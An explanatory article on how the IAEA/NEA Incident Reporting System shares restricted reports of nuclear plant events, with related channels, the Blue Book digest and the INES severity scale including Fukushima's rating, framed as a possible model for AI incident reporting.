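# The IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System: restricted sharing of nuclear event reports, and its use as a model for AI

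## Why countries share reports of nuclear events, and by which channels

The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS) is a database through which countries with nuclear power programmes share detailed reports of faults, errors and accidents at their plants. It is run jointly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations-affiliated organisation that sets international nuclear safety standards, and the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a semi-autonomous body of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Only approved users can read the reports. The public gets much less detail, through severity ratings of events on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) and a digest of lessons, called the Blue Book, that the two agencies publish about every three years. The system has run for more than forty years, and its record interests people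 in other fields, including those who want governments to set up an international database of AI incidents.

### What goes wrong at a plant, and why it matters elsewhere

A nuclear plant's operator is the company or state body that runs it and has prime responsibility for its safety. A national regulator licenses the plant, inspects it and requires the operator to report hazards. Both define an event broadly, as any unplanned occurrence that matters for safety, from a failed valve to a melted core. Nearly all events are at the minor end of that range. NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), the seventh Blue Book, covers the 246 reports that countries filed in those years. Consultants read them all and counted 153, or 62%, that involved human performance. Typical errors are leaving a valve partly open, using the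 wrong switch, or not returning equipment to service after maintenance.

Small failures at nuclear plants rarely hurt anyone, because plants are designed with several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. These failures are still worth studying, since a layer can be missing for months before it is needed. An emergency diesel generator that fails to start in a routine test does no harm while the grid is up, but the reactor's cooling may depend on it if the grid goes down. The NEA and IAEA use the word "precursor" for a condition of apparently low safety significance that can escalate into a serious incident if nobody monitors it.

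No country sees enough accident precursors to learn from its own alone. At the end of 2024, 415 power reactors were operating worldwide, according to IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). They are spread over about thirty countries, many of which have only a handful. A small number of vendors supplied most of the reactors, so plants on different continents share designs, pumps and spare parts. The plants also share the problems of ageing, as about 67% of the reactors have run for thirty years or more. Manufacturing defects in replacement parts for older diesel generators appeared repeatedly in IRS reports from 2015 to 2017, and operators abroad who stock the same parts have good reason to want to know about them.

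Errors in the way people work can also recur at other plants. In those reports, the NEA and IAEA noticed that experienced maintenance staff rely less on written procedures and make up for small flaws in them, while newer staff follow the same old procedures to the letter. Any plant whose experienced staff are retiring could have this problem, whatever its reactor type.

The agencies look for recurring events for the same reason. They define a recurring event as one whose causes and actual or potential safety significance are the same as, or similar to, those of an earlier event in the industry. The earlier event may have happened decades before, at another company's plant in another country. Without a way to share reports across borders, nobody would recognise the second event as a repeat.

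Reporting an event takes work and may embarrass the country that does it, and most of the benefit goes to others. In exchange, that country gets everyone else's reports. This exchange was explicit in the system's original rules, which the OECD Council attached to its *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant Incident Reporting System*. A country without a nuclear plant could join as an observer and read the reports, provided it agreed to start reporting if it ever acquired a reactor. Countries also share reports to protect their own plants, because an accident anywhere can close plants that had no part in it. The German government shut eight reactors within months of the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan.

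### The duty in Article 19

The sharing of experience has also had a basis in treaty law since the 1990s. A diplomatic conference in Vienna adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) on 17 June 1994, and it entered into force on 24 October 1996. By April 2026 it had 98 parties, according to the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026). Of these, 37 had nuclear power plants in operation, under construction or permanently shut down.

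Article 19 of the Convention covers plant operation. According to the NEA and IAEA, it requires each party to take appropriate steps to ensure that programmes exist to collect and analyse operating experience (what people learn from events and faults in running plants, including minor ones) and that someone acts on the results. Each party must also see that other operators, regulators and international bodies learn of "important experience" through "existing mechanisms".

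The wording of Article 19 leaves states considerable discretion. A state must take "appropriate" steps to share "important" experience, and in the first instance it judges for itself what those words mean. It must use existing mechanisms, but the article doesn't specify which one, how often or how soon. The IRS is an obvious candidate, and the agencies hold that the article reinforced its role, yet they also describe reporting to it as a voluntary commitment. Each country appoints a national co-ordinator, who submits a report when he or she considers an event to be of international interest. Before the Convention existed, *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issues*, a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, described much the same position, in which the host country or the individual utility decides what gets reported.

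Peer pressure backs the duty. According to the IAEA, parties submit national reports, put written questions to one another and discuss the answers in groups of countries at a review meeting. For the April 2026 meeting, parties asked 5,481 questions and answered all but 79. Thirteen parties sent no national report, but none of them has a nuclear power plant, so the countries that matter most for operating experience do take part and answer questions. The process is better suited to examining whether a country has a sound reporting programme than to discovering a particular event that the country kept to itself.

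### How the IRS began, and who belongs to it

The IRS had been running for well over a decade by the time of the 1994 treaty, although published accounts differ on when it started. The NEA and IAEA date it to 1978, when the NEA established a system for exchanging information on safety-related events, and say OECD countries formally approved its operation in 1981. *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*, an IAEA page describing the agency's databases, gives the date as 1980.

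The preamble to the OECD Council's text refers to reporting arrangements that had been running on a trial basis since 1980, on the initiative of the NEA's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. The trial began the year after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which an earlier event at a similar plant had foreshadowed. Most likely, the NEA decided to create an exchange in 1978, and countries began to use it under common arrangements in 1980.

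The OECD Council cannot have adopted the Recommendation in 1981, because it based the text on a proposal that the NEA's Steering Committee made on 18 October 1982 and on a paper whose number, C(83)6, points to 1983. The better date for the Council's formal act is 1983. Perhaps a lower body gave the 1981 approval. The system was in use by then, since the agencies' annual count of reports begins in 1981 with 97. An OECD Recommendation expresses a political commitment and has no legal force, and this one asked countries to exchange information "in accordance with their own rules".

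Also in 1983, the IAEA extended the system to all its member states with nuclear power programmes. This opened it to countries outside the OECD, including the Soviet Union and India, and so to reactor designs that Western regulators knew poorly. The first comprehensive database, the Advanced Incident Reporting System, followed in 1995, and the IAEA then took over handling reports and checking their quality. In 2009 the agencies replaced the name Incident Reporting System with the present one to signal a wider interest in all kinds of operating experience, but kept the initials. The 2020 Blue Book still uses both names. By then the database held more than 4,300 reports, and the NEA had moved into it a separate collection on faults in plant design and construction. The current rulebook is the IAEA's *IRS Guidelines* (2022).

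Membership has grown slowly. The 2020 Blue Book gives the number of participating countries as 35 in its text but lists 36 by name. The IAEA counted 37 in 2022. The Blue Book's list includes almost every country then generating nuclear power, as well as Italy and Lithuania, which had closed their reactors, and Poland, which had never run a power reactor. Iran is on the list but is not among the 98 parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, so it belongs to the IRS without having any obligations under Article 19. Bangladesh, Egypt and Türkiye, which were building their first plants in 2026, are parties to the Convention but were not yet members of the IRS when the list was drawn up.

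Not every member country attends the system's meetings. NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025) recorded 35 participants from 23 countries at the national co-ordinators' meeting near Paris in autumn 2025, while the system had 37 member countries three years earlier. Participants heard more than twenty presentations on recent events and used them to judge whether something similar could happen in their own countries.

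### The other channels

The IRS is one of several channels through which countries can share news of a nuclear event. The channels differ mainly in who reads the reports and how quickly the news must arrive.

| Channel | Purpose | Who sends | Who reads | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | Causes of events at power plants, and lessons from them | National co-ordinators | Approved users in participating countries | Preliminary report within a month if urgent; full report later |
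| INES | A plain rating of how serious an event is | National authorities | The public and the media | Early, to accompany news of the event |
| Early Notification Convention | Warning of an accident whose release could cross a border | The state where it happens | Affected states and the IAEA | At once |
| WANO (World Association of Nuclear Operators) | Lessons from events, shared within the industry | Operators | Member operators, in confidence | Set by WANO for its members |
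| IRSRR | Causes of events at research reactors, and lessons from them | National co-ordinators | National co-ordinators, their deputies and some IAEA staff | After analysis |
| FINAS | Causes of events at nuclear fuel facilities, and lessons from them | National co-ordinators | Authorised users in participating countries | After analysis |

The same broken pump may be reported to both the IRS and WANO, but the two systems differ in who owns the information. Operators founded WANO in 1989 and run it for themselves. The NEA and IAEA note that operators typically have several sources of operating experience, including some they manage themselves, whereas regulators have fewer. The IRS therefore matters more to regulators than its modest size suggests. INES, which the two agencies developed in 1990, is for a different audience and contains no analysis of causes that an engineer could use.

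The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is meant to warn other states quickly. In April 1986 the Soviet Union did not disclose the explosion at Chernobyl until a Swedish plant detected the fallout. States adopted the Convention on 26 September, five months after the accident, and it took effect a month later, once three states had consented to be bound, according to a note to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It applies to accidents that could release radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for the safety of another state. Fallout reaches countries that have no reactors, so the Convention's membership is far wider than that of the IRS. NEA's status page, *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, lists 136 parties, including four international organisations.

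Emergency alerts are useful only if the people who receive them respond. In 2024, 42% of national emergency contact points confirmed the IAEA's test messages, down from 51% the year before. The IAEA also learned that year of 178 events that involved, or might have involved, nuclear or radiological facilities or activities. Some of this information came from national authorities and some from earthquake alerts and press reports, so even the emergency channel does not rely wholly on states to report events.

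Research reactors and fuel facilities have their own databases, built on the same plan as the IRS. The Fuel Incident Notification and Analysis System (FINAS), also a joint venture of the two agencies, dates from 1992 and covers the plants that make and process nuclear fuel. It had 36 participating countries in 2022, and grew from 39 to 41 in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025). Those 41 countries have more than 92% of the world's fuel facilities, yet FINAS had only 312 reports by the end of 2024, or about ten a year.

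The Incident Reporting System for Research Reactors (IRSRR), which the IAEA has run since 1997, had 62 member countries in 2022, many more than the IRS, because many countries have a small reactor for science or medicine but no nuclear power. It is also the most closed of the three. Hardesty, in *The IAEA Incident Reporting System for Research Reactors*, a set of slides by the US national co-ordinator, names operators, regulators and designers as the intended audience, but only national co-ordinators, their deputies and selected IAEA staff can open the database. Everyone else has to wait for a published digest, the first of which covered the seventeen years to September 2014. These systems depend heavily on goodwill. In one of Hardesty's examples, an operator told the regulator about a fault in its reactor's temperature instruments as a courtesy, though it had no duty to report the fault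 to anyone.

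## How a report travels through the restricted system

A report that a country filed with the IRS between 2015 and 2017 describes a flood inside a plant. Staff were topping up a system of purified water when it overflowed. Corrosion residue had clogged the end of the pipe that should have drained the excess, so the water backed up into the control room's ventilation area and the electrical building. From there it ran down to lower levels through openings that should have been watertight. The water blocked the control rods, which operators move in and out of the core to regulate the nuclear reaction, and disabled one of the two trains (duplicate sets of equipment) of the system that shuts the reactor down automatically. The reactor stayed out of service for about 50 days.

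A fault in a minor water system had disabled vital equipment, and plants in other countries have minor water systems too. The NEA and IAEA chose this report as one of six from those years to summarise individually for the public. By then it had gone through the restricted system, where one person's decision started the process.

### The co-ordinator's decision

Reporting starts in the country where the event occurred. Under Article 19 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a state must ensure that the licence holder reports significant incidents to the regulator in a timely manner. The report goes further only if the national co-ordinator submits it to the IRS, which is voluntary. The NEA and IAEA regard national reporting as the foundation of the system, since a co-ordinator can pass on only what operators have reported and someone in the country has analysed.

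The original reporting criteria, set out in guidelines that the OECD attached to its 1983 Recommendation, listed eight categories of incident to be reported to the NEA Secretariat.

| Category (1983) | Example |
|---|---|
| Significant release of, or exposure to, radioactive material | A member of the public receives a dose above the authorised limit |
| Significant degradation of safety-related systems | The control rod system or the emergency core cooling fails |
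| Significant deficiencies in design, construction, operation or safety evaluation | A design error could, if nobody corrects it, cost the plant a required safety function |
| Significant generic problems | A series of incidents, none of them important alone |
| Significant consequential actions | The regulator changes a licence or a design requirement because of an incident |
| Incidents of potential safety significance | A near miss with no real consequences |
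| Unusual external events, man-made or natural | An earthquake stronger than the one the plant must be able to shut down safely in |
| Significant public interest | Only incidents with direct relevance for plant safety |

The flood would qualify under the second category, which includes failures of the control rod system. An event can be reportable even if nothing breaks. Another of the six reports that the agencies summarised describes a canal embankment upstream of a plant. The operator had recalculated the embankment's strength with better soil data and found that part of it would not withstand the earthquake for which the plant was designed. No earthquake had happened and no water had escaped, but a breach could have flooded the site and led to a severe accident. This was reportable under the 1983 list as a deficiency in design or safety evaluation.

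The list still leaves much to judgement, so two co-ordinators could apply it to the same leak and reach different decisions. Seven of the eight headings contain the word "significant" or "significance", and none of the examples includes a number. The limits mentioned in the guidelines are "authorised" limits, which depend on each country's own rules.

By 2020 there was more emphasis on whether the co-ordinator thought an event was of international interest. The NEA and IAEA still expected countries to follow the guidelines and report events that matter for safety or hold lessons for others, and also urged them to report low-level events, near misses and recurring events. The change is smaller than it looks, because the 1983 list was never binding.

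The reporting rules have become much longer. The 1983 guidelines, including the list of criteria and a blank form, fill about six pages. The IAEA (1998) issued joint reporting guidelines with the NEA, then replaced them in 2010. In the 2020 Blue Book, the agencies said that the IAEA was reviewing its coding manual to give countries more guidance on which events to report. The review led to new editions in 2022. The current IAEA guidelines are 70 pages long, and the IAEA's companion *Manual for IRS Coding* (2022) is 106. The Blue Book's account of how the system works in practice predates these editions, so the details may have changed.

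Under the 1983 guidelines, the Secretariat could ask a country about an incident that its co-ordinator had not reported, if it had learned of the incident elsewhere and the incident appeared to meet the reporting criteria. It could not compel an answer. Any participant could also request more detail on a particular incident through the Secretariat, which then sent the answer to all the other participants.

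### A month for the first news

The 1983 guidelines set deadlines for each stage. A country could send a short report within one month, with a brief description and any preliminary assessment, but then had to follow it with a detailed one. It could also go straight to a detailed report, as a rule within three months, which the OECD expected many countries to do. These deadlines ran from when the incident occurred or when somebody identified it. This matters for faults like the weak embankment, which may exist for decades before anyone notices them. The Secretariat had three working days to forward whatever it received.

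In the 2020 version of the procedure, a short preliminary report can go out within a month of the event if the co-ordinator considers the information time-sensitive. The main report comes afterwards, and the NEA and IAEA mention no deadline for it. A follow-up report covers relevant information that emerges later. When an event or series of events points to a problem that many plants may share, the co-ordinator can also write a "generic event report" on the problem as a whole.

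The stages are separate because a thorough explanation of a failure can take months. Staff have to inspect the equipment, interview people and go through maintenance records. Meanwhile, an engineer abroad may have the same equipment in service and would prefer an incomplete warning now to a complete one next year. In the case of the flood, one month would have passed while the reactor was still shut down, so a preliminary report could have prompted other plants to check their drainage pipes before the affected plant finished its repairs.

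### What a main report contains

A main report opens with a title, a date, a description of the plant and a short abstract. The rest, as the NEA and IAEA describe it, consists of:

- a narrative description of what happened;
- a safety assessment, which covers the direct causes, the consequences and the implications;
- the results of a root cause analysis, if there is one;
- the corrective actions;
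- the lessons learned;
- guide words, which are standard codes that let users find the report later.

Countries often add photographs and diagrams of the affected parts of the plant.

Much of this goes back to 1983, when the detailed report had twelve items, beginning with the names of the plant, unit and licensee. It also included the reactor's type and manufacturer, its authorised power, its state when the incident began and how staff detected the problem. These items let readers in other countries judge whether the event could happen in their own. For example, a pump fault matters most to operators who have the same pump, and a fault that staff found only by luck is more worrying than one that set off an alarm.

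The treatment of causes has changed the most. The 1983 form had a line for "possible causes", whereas a main report now separates the direct cause from the root cause. In the flood, the direct cause was a clogged pipe. The root cause was a maintenance decision. The plant thought the water system had little bearing on safety, so it did no detailed preventive maintenance on it. Clearing the pipe deals with the direct cause at one plant, but a regulator elsewhere can act on the root cause by asking its own operators which of their "minor" systems sit above or beside electrical equipment.

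Root cause analysis is also the part that a report is most likely to lack, which is why the agencies qualify it with "if available". A country that files promptly may not have finished the analysis, and the follow-up report exists partly to supply it.

### The coding check and the alert

Once the co-ordinator submits a report, the IAEA checks its quality, particularly its codes. The co-ordinator chooses these from the manual, and one report can have several from the same set. IAEA staff review the coding of every report to make it more consistent.

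Codes let analysts find and compare related reports. For the 2015 to 2017 reports on human performance, co-ordinators applied codes from a list of fourteen to describe what had gone wrong. They used "control of task", which the agencies group with independent checking of work, 44 times and "verbal communication" ten times. An analyst studying failures of checking can retrieve those 44 reports and compare them. If one country files a wrongly set valve under "self-check practices" and another files the same mistake under "procedure compliance", a search on either code will miss one of the two reports. The current 106-page manual, which replaced the IAEA's *Manual for IRS Coding* (2011), is largely meant to prevent such inconsistencies.

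Users can search the reports by code or by full text. The NEA and IAEA have suggested adding semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact words, so that later generations of experts can still find old lessons.

The IAEA checks only the report. By the agencies' description, it does not send inspectors to the plant or repeat the operator's analysis. If a co-ordinator's account of the causes is wrong or incomplete, a foreign specialist who reads it and asks a question is most likely to notice.

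After the check, the report goes into a web database and registered users are notified by e-mail. In the 1980s the NEA sent reports to each country's co-ordinator, who also had to distribute them at home. Users can now read new reports directly, so a slow or overworked co-ordinator is less of an obstacle. When the system's Technical Committee met in October 2025, it mainly discussed maintaining and upgrading the platform, which the NEA calls the Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations.

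### Who may read it

The IAEA and NEA issue passwords for the system according to each user's need to know. Registered users in the member states can read the complete reports, but the public cannot. The agencies say this restriction encourages openness among participants.

The 1983 system relied on documents, had no passwords, and used two classes of secrecy. Unless the reporting country asked for something else, a report went out as "Restricted", the routine classification for OECD documents at the time. This classification was fairly loose, since the competent authority in each receiving country decided how much further to distribute the report there, provided the use was for "official purposes".

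The guidelines did not define "official purposes", but they named utilities and manufacturers among those who should benefit from the system, so the OECD evidently meant reports to reach the companies that run and build plants. Each country's authority decided whether an engineer at a given company saw a report, and a cautious authority could choose not to pass it on.

A reporting country could instead ask for "Confidential". The report then went only to organisations or persons on a list, and anyone who wanted to pass it on needed the reporting country's permission first. This let the reporting country control further sharing, which the receiving country controlled for a Restricted report. A co-ordinator with an embarrassing event could therefore tell a few people instead of nobody, which gave them a reason to file a report. However, the plants with the most to learn might not be on the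 list.

In their 2020 account, the NEA and IAEA mention only a single group of registered users and no equivalent of the Confidential class. If that is the whole arrangement, a country can no longer limit a report to selected readers and can only choose what to leave out of it.

Under the 1983 rules, observer countries had the same reading rights as participants. Participants could write their reports in English or French, the two official languages of the OECD. If a country used neither, its co-ordinator had to translate the technical account, and perhaps a root cause analysis written for the domestic regulator, before anyone abroad could read it.

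### What co-ordinators and analysts do with the reports

The 1983 guidelines allowed the co-ordinators to meet to review the system only with the approval of the NEA's Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations. They now meet every year. According to the IAEA's *Technical Meeting for National Coordinators of the International Reporting System*, a page announcing the 2025 meeting near Paris, most of the week was set aside for presenting recent events and discussing the safety issues they raised. The Technical Committee was then to discuss IAEA and NEA activities for 2026 and matters from the system's Advisory Committee. The last day was reserved for the NEA's Expert Group on Operating Experience.

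Only co-ordinators, regulators, the organisations responsible for nuclear installations and the technical support organisations that advise regulators could attend the presentations. Each participant needed a nomination from a government, a national delegate to an NEA committee or an international organisation such as WANO. The Technical Committee was open only to co-ordinators and their alternates.

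Countries file about 80 reports a year, but the 2025 meeting had time for just over twenty presentations, so most reports are never presented in person. At a meeting, unlike in a database, someone who has read about a blocked drain can ask the speaker how the operators noticed the water and whether the plant had had similar trouble before. The committee of co-ordinators also selects topics and particular reports for further analysis, and sends its conclusions to the participating countries.

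The European Union Clearinghouse, a network based in Petten in the Netherlands, does much of the longer analysis. Its members are mainly the EU's nuclear regulators and technical support organisations. It writes topical studies, each of which brings together IRS reports from many countries on one kind of problem. This is useful for events that look like bad luck when they happen once. An operator with one failed diesel generator replaces the faulty part, but a collection of similar failures can show that the manufacturer has been supplying defective parts.

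National regulators also use the reports. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority reviews IRS information along with domestic experience and uses what it learns in its inspections, according to Kataoka's *Operating Experience Feedback Activities in International Organizations*. Some of the lessons reach other kinds of installation. For example, the IAEA (2024) included an analysis of recent events at power plants in its public digest for research reactors.

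### How the Blue Book is made

The Blue Book is the system's only regular product that the agencies write for outsiders as well as specialists. The NEA and IAEA published the first edition, covering 1996 to 1999, in 2000. They had published five more by 2018. The seventh, covering 2015 to 2017, came out in 2020 and appears to be the latest.

To prepare it, consultants met in Vienna for five days in July 2018 and sorted all 246 reports into three categories: human performance, equipment issues, and management and oversight. A report could go into more than one category. A generator failure caused by a manufacturing defect was an equipment issue, but it also counted under management if the report listed poor maintenance as a cause. The national co-ordinators approved the new structure in October. A second group of consultants met the following week to look for trends, extract the lessons and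 draft the text.

The agencies changed the structure in response to comments from readers of the previous edition, and to avoid repeating the same categories of event in every edition regardless of what the reports contained. They also added a glossary and hoped to reach readers outside the nuclear industry.

The digest is slow. The first five editions appeared within about two years of the last events they covered. The sixth, covering 2012 to 2014, came out in 2018, and the seventh took three years. A report from early 2012 could therefore be six years old before the digest made any of its content public, while registered users received an e-mail about it as soon as it entered the database.

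The authors also refuse to compare countries or reactor types, and they warn that the number of reports does not measure how safe plants are. Avoiding comparisons helps the system because a country that reports diligently doesn't end up at the top of a published table of incidents.

### What the public digest leaves out

Most of the lessons in the Blue Book come from reading many reports together, and some are much more useful than others. One is "It is important for operators to develop and maintain a questioning attitude". Nobody at a nuclear plant would dispute this, but it is hard to act on. A much more specific lesson is that very low air pressure outside can trip an emergency diesel generator's protection against high pressure in its crankcase, and the generator will then not start again until somebody resets it by hand. An engineer can check for that the same day, without knowing where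 it happened.

Only the six selected reports, about one in forty, are described individually. The NEA and IAEA state that they removed some technical details from these too, and that registered users can see the complete versions. The flood example shows how much is removed. The middle column of the table below is inferred from the standard contents of a main report.

| Part of the report | What a full report on the flood would hold | What the Blue Book gives |
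|---|---|---|
| Identification | Date, reactor type and other characteristics of the plant | The name of the water system |
| Narrative | The state of the reactor at the start, how staff found the water, what they did and when | The path of the water from the overflow to the lower levels |
| Safety assessment | Which safety functions were lost, for how long, and what was still available | The blocked rods, the lost protection train and the 50-day outage |
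| Root cause | Why the pipe clogged unnoticed and why the openings were not watertight | The pipe was clogged, and such systems get no detailed preventive maintenance |
| Corrective actions | Repairs, inspections and changes to the maintenance schedule | Nothing |
| Lessons | Those that the reporting country drew | One: maintain minor systems if their failure can damage important ones |
| Guide words | Codes for the systems, causes and activities involved | Nothing |
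| Illustrations | Photographs and diagrams of the affected parts | One photograph of the corroded pipe |

The edited summary still has a good lesson, which a reader at another plant could use to list minor systems to inspect. But it omits the reactor type and any diagram of the building, so the reader can't compare designs to tell whether water in the same place would do the same damage elsewhere. It also leaves out how the operators shut the reactor down and kept it safe with the control rods blocked, which is probably the first thing a control-room supervisor would want to know.

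A person living near a plant cannot tell from this account whether the event happened there, or even which country it happened in. The account also omits the year, and the reporting period is only a rough guide to it because a country may file a report well after the event.

The anonymity is imperfect. The agencies withhold the name of the plant below the weak embankment but print two aerial views of the site and its surroundings, so anyone who knows the area would have a fair chance of recognising the canal.

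## How the INES scale rates events for the public

Unlike the Blue Book, an INES announcement names the plant. It also gives the event a level from 0 to 7, which should mean the same thing in every country.

The IAEA and NEA created the scale after accidents in the 1980s drew worldwide press coverage. They took earthquake scales as a model and built on scales that France and Japan were already using. At first INES applied only to nuclear power plants. The agencies later extended it to all civil nuclear installations, and then to the transport of radioactive material and to radiation sources in hospitals and industry. It excludes military activities, malicious acts, harm to patients during treatment, and accidents with no bearing on radiation or nuclear safety, such as a worker's fall.

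The criteria described here come from the 2008 edition of *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (IAEA, 2009). In April 2018, officials from 51 countries reviewed a draft revision that updated the technical data behind the criteria (IAEA, 2018), so later editions may change some of the figures.

### The levels

The IAEA calls events at Levels 1 to 3 incidents and those at Levels 4 to 7 accidents. Level 0, or "below scale", is for events with no safety significance. Each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below it.

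| Level | Name | Example | Release to the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | More than about 50,000 |
| 6 | Serious accident | Explosion of a waste tank at Kyshtym, Soviet Union, 1957 | About 5,000 to 50,000 |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Windscale reactor fire, UK, 1957 | About 500 to 5,000 |
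| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Fatal exposure of workers at Tokaimura, Japan, 1999 | Tens to hundreds |
| 3 | Serious incident | Fire that disabled safety systems at Vandellos, Spain, 1989 | Other criteria apply |
| 2 | Incident | Failures in emergency power at Forsmark, Sweden, 2006 | Other criteria apply |
| 1 | Anomaly | Breach of a plant's operating limits | Other criteria apply |

A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second. The boundaries between levels are approximate, because early estimates of a release are approximate too.

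### Three areas of impact

Raters assess each event for its impact on people and the environment, on the radiological barriers inside the plant, and on defence in depth. The highest of the three results becomes the rating.

To rate an event's effect on people and the environment, raters look at how much radioactive material escaped or what doses people received. The quantity released matters most for the largest accidents, because a rating based on doses alone would understate a severe accident if people were evacuated quickly. For smaller events, the raters look at doses. One radiation death puts an event at Level 4 or higher, and one member of the public receiving more than 10 millisieverts, about four years of natural background radiation, puts it at Level 2 or higher. The level rises by one if at least ten people exceed that dose and by two if at least a hundred do.

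The 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, shows how the number of deaths affects the rating. Scrap collectors broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source, and four people died. The amount of radioactive material released was far too small for Level 4, but the deaths put the accident at Level 5.

The barriers criterion applies only to major facilities. It covers accidents like Three Mile Island, where more than 10% of the fuel melted but the containment held, and the highest possible dose to anyone off the site was only 0.8 millisieverts. The accident rates Level 5 because more than a few per cent of the core melted. The IAEA notes that without this criterion, a core melt with an intact containment would rate no higher than Level 3.

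Most events do no harm, and for these the raters look at defence in depth. At a reactor running at power, they consider how badly the safety equipment had degraded, whether something happened that required it, and if not, how likely that was. They can add one level if several pieces of equipment failed from the same cause, if procedures were inadequate, or if the event exposed a weak safety culture. Forsmark's Level 2 rating includes an added level for a common cause in the emergency power supply.

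A rating based only on defence in depth can't exceed Level 3, however close the plant came to disaster. The flood that blocked control rods would be a Level 3 at most if no radioactive material escaped. This limit separates near misses from accidents, but it also groups a wide range of near misses into three levels.

### Who decides, and how fast the public hears

The country where an event happens rates it. Participation is voluntary, and more than sixty countries had appointed INES national officers by 2009. These officers typically make or review the rating and send it to the IAEA.

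Countries divide the work of rating events differently between the operator and the regulator. An operator knows its plant best, but the public may not trust it after an accident. The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014), a guide to running a national rating process, recommends as good practice that the operator propose the rating and the regulator agree to it, even at Levels 0 and 1. Where there are many small operators, as with industrial radiation sources, the regulator should do the rating. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require the companies it licenses to classify events.

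The IAEA encourages countries to report an event internationally, within 24 hours if possible, when it rates Level 2 or higher or attracts international public interest. When too little is known for a firm rating, the country should issue a provisional one, explain any later change, and ideally settle the final rating within six months. Events at Levels 0 and 1 are mostly reported only within the country.

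National officers submit a rating form through a restricted IAEA portal that governments also use for emergencies. The form appears on a public website, the Nuclear Events Web-based System (NEWS), where anyone can read about the past year's events and sign up for e-mail alerts. Under the 2008 rules, the public could not see the form, which includes the basis for the rating. By 2014 the IAEA was posting it automatically, so outsiders could see some of the reasoning as well as the rating. The public still needed a national officer's permission to see archives and technical documents.

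### From Level 5 to Level 7 at Fukushima Daiichi

An accident releases a mixture of radioactive substances, and a terabecquerel of one can do far more harm than a terabecquerel of another. INES therefore converts everything to an equivalent quantity of iodine-131, a common product of reactor accidents. The conversion factor for each substance compares the dose an adult would receive from the same quantity released to the air:

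Dose = inhalation dose + dose over 50 years from material on the ground

For each unit of exposure to the airborne material, iodine-131 gives about 2.4 units of dose through inhalation and 2.7 from the ground, or 5.1 in total. Caesium-137 gives about 13 through inhalation and 195 from the ground, or 208 in total, so its factor relative to iodine-131 is about 40 (208 divided by 5.1). The factor is high because caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years and stays in the soil, whereas iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days. The IAEA leaves out doses from food because it assumes authorities will keep contaminated food off the market, and it gives noble gases a factor of zero.

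At Fukushima Daiichi, the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power to the cooling systems and, within hours, to most of the instruments. The loss of cooling was enough for a Level 3 rating under the INES defence-in-depth criterion. Nobody yet knew how much fuel had melted or how much material had escaped, so the true rating could have been anywhere from Level 3 to Level 7, as the IAEA later acknowledged.

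Japan's regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), issued a provisional Level 4 for Unit 1 on 12 March. On 18 March it raised the rating to Level 5 for each of Units 1, 2 and 3 because of damage to their cores. The barriers criterion goes no higher than Level 5, however much fuel melts, so a Level 7 rating requires an estimate of the release.

Japan published two such estimates on 12 April. NISA based its estimate on an analysis of the state of the reactors, while the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate advisory body, worked backwards from radiation measurements in the environment. The table lists both figures, in terabecquerels, alongside the IAEA's worked example based on Chernobyl.

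| Estimate | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Caesium × 40 | Iodine-131 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, Fukushima | 130,000 | 6,000 | 240,000 | 370,000 |
| Nuclear Safety Commission, Fukushima | 150,000 | 12,000 | 480,000 | 630,000 |
| IAEA, Chernobyl | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 3,400,000 | 5,400,000 |

The Chernobyl total includes 200,000 terabecquerels for strontium-90, which has a factor of 20.

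NISA's total was seven times the Level 7 threshold of about 50,000, and the Commission's was almost thirteen times the threshold. NISA therefore gave the whole site a single provisional rating of Level 7. The two bodies' caesium estimates differed by a factor of two, but this did not affect the rating because NISA's iodine figure alone exceeded the threshold. The rating also stayed the same in June, when NISA roughly doubled its total to about 770,000.

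The rating rose in April because the authorities finally had a figure for the release to the air, not because the accident had become worse. Most of that release had taken place in mid-March. The figure did not include contaminated water that leaked into the sea.

### Countries rate their own accidents

Critics of INES object that the country with the most to lose from a high rating also assigns it. In its 2014 guidance, the IAEA warns that operators may press for a low rating, particularly if they use ratings to measure performance, and that regulators may press for a higher one than the event justifies. It recommends that operators have their ratings done by staff who do not run the plant.

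The IAEA does not overrule a country's rating. A standing committee of experts reviews the ratings that countries report to find where the manual needs clearer guidance, but it has no authority to rate events. The IAEA also asks other governments to refrain from "second guessing" a rating during an accident, because only the organisations managing it have the detailed information. The obvious background to this advice is the 2011 accident in Japan. On 15 March, when Japan's rating was still at Level 4, the head of the French nuclear safety authority publicly put the accident at Level 6. On 23 March, Greenpeace published an analysis by Helmut Hirsch, a German nuclear consultant, that put it at Level 7 based on French and Austrian estimates of the release.

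Both outsiders were closer to the final rating than the Japanese authorities were. The IAEA's argument is reasonable for the first hours of an accident, when foreign experts know little and a wrong guess could cause alarm. It is much weaker after a week or two, when instruments in other countries are detecting the release.

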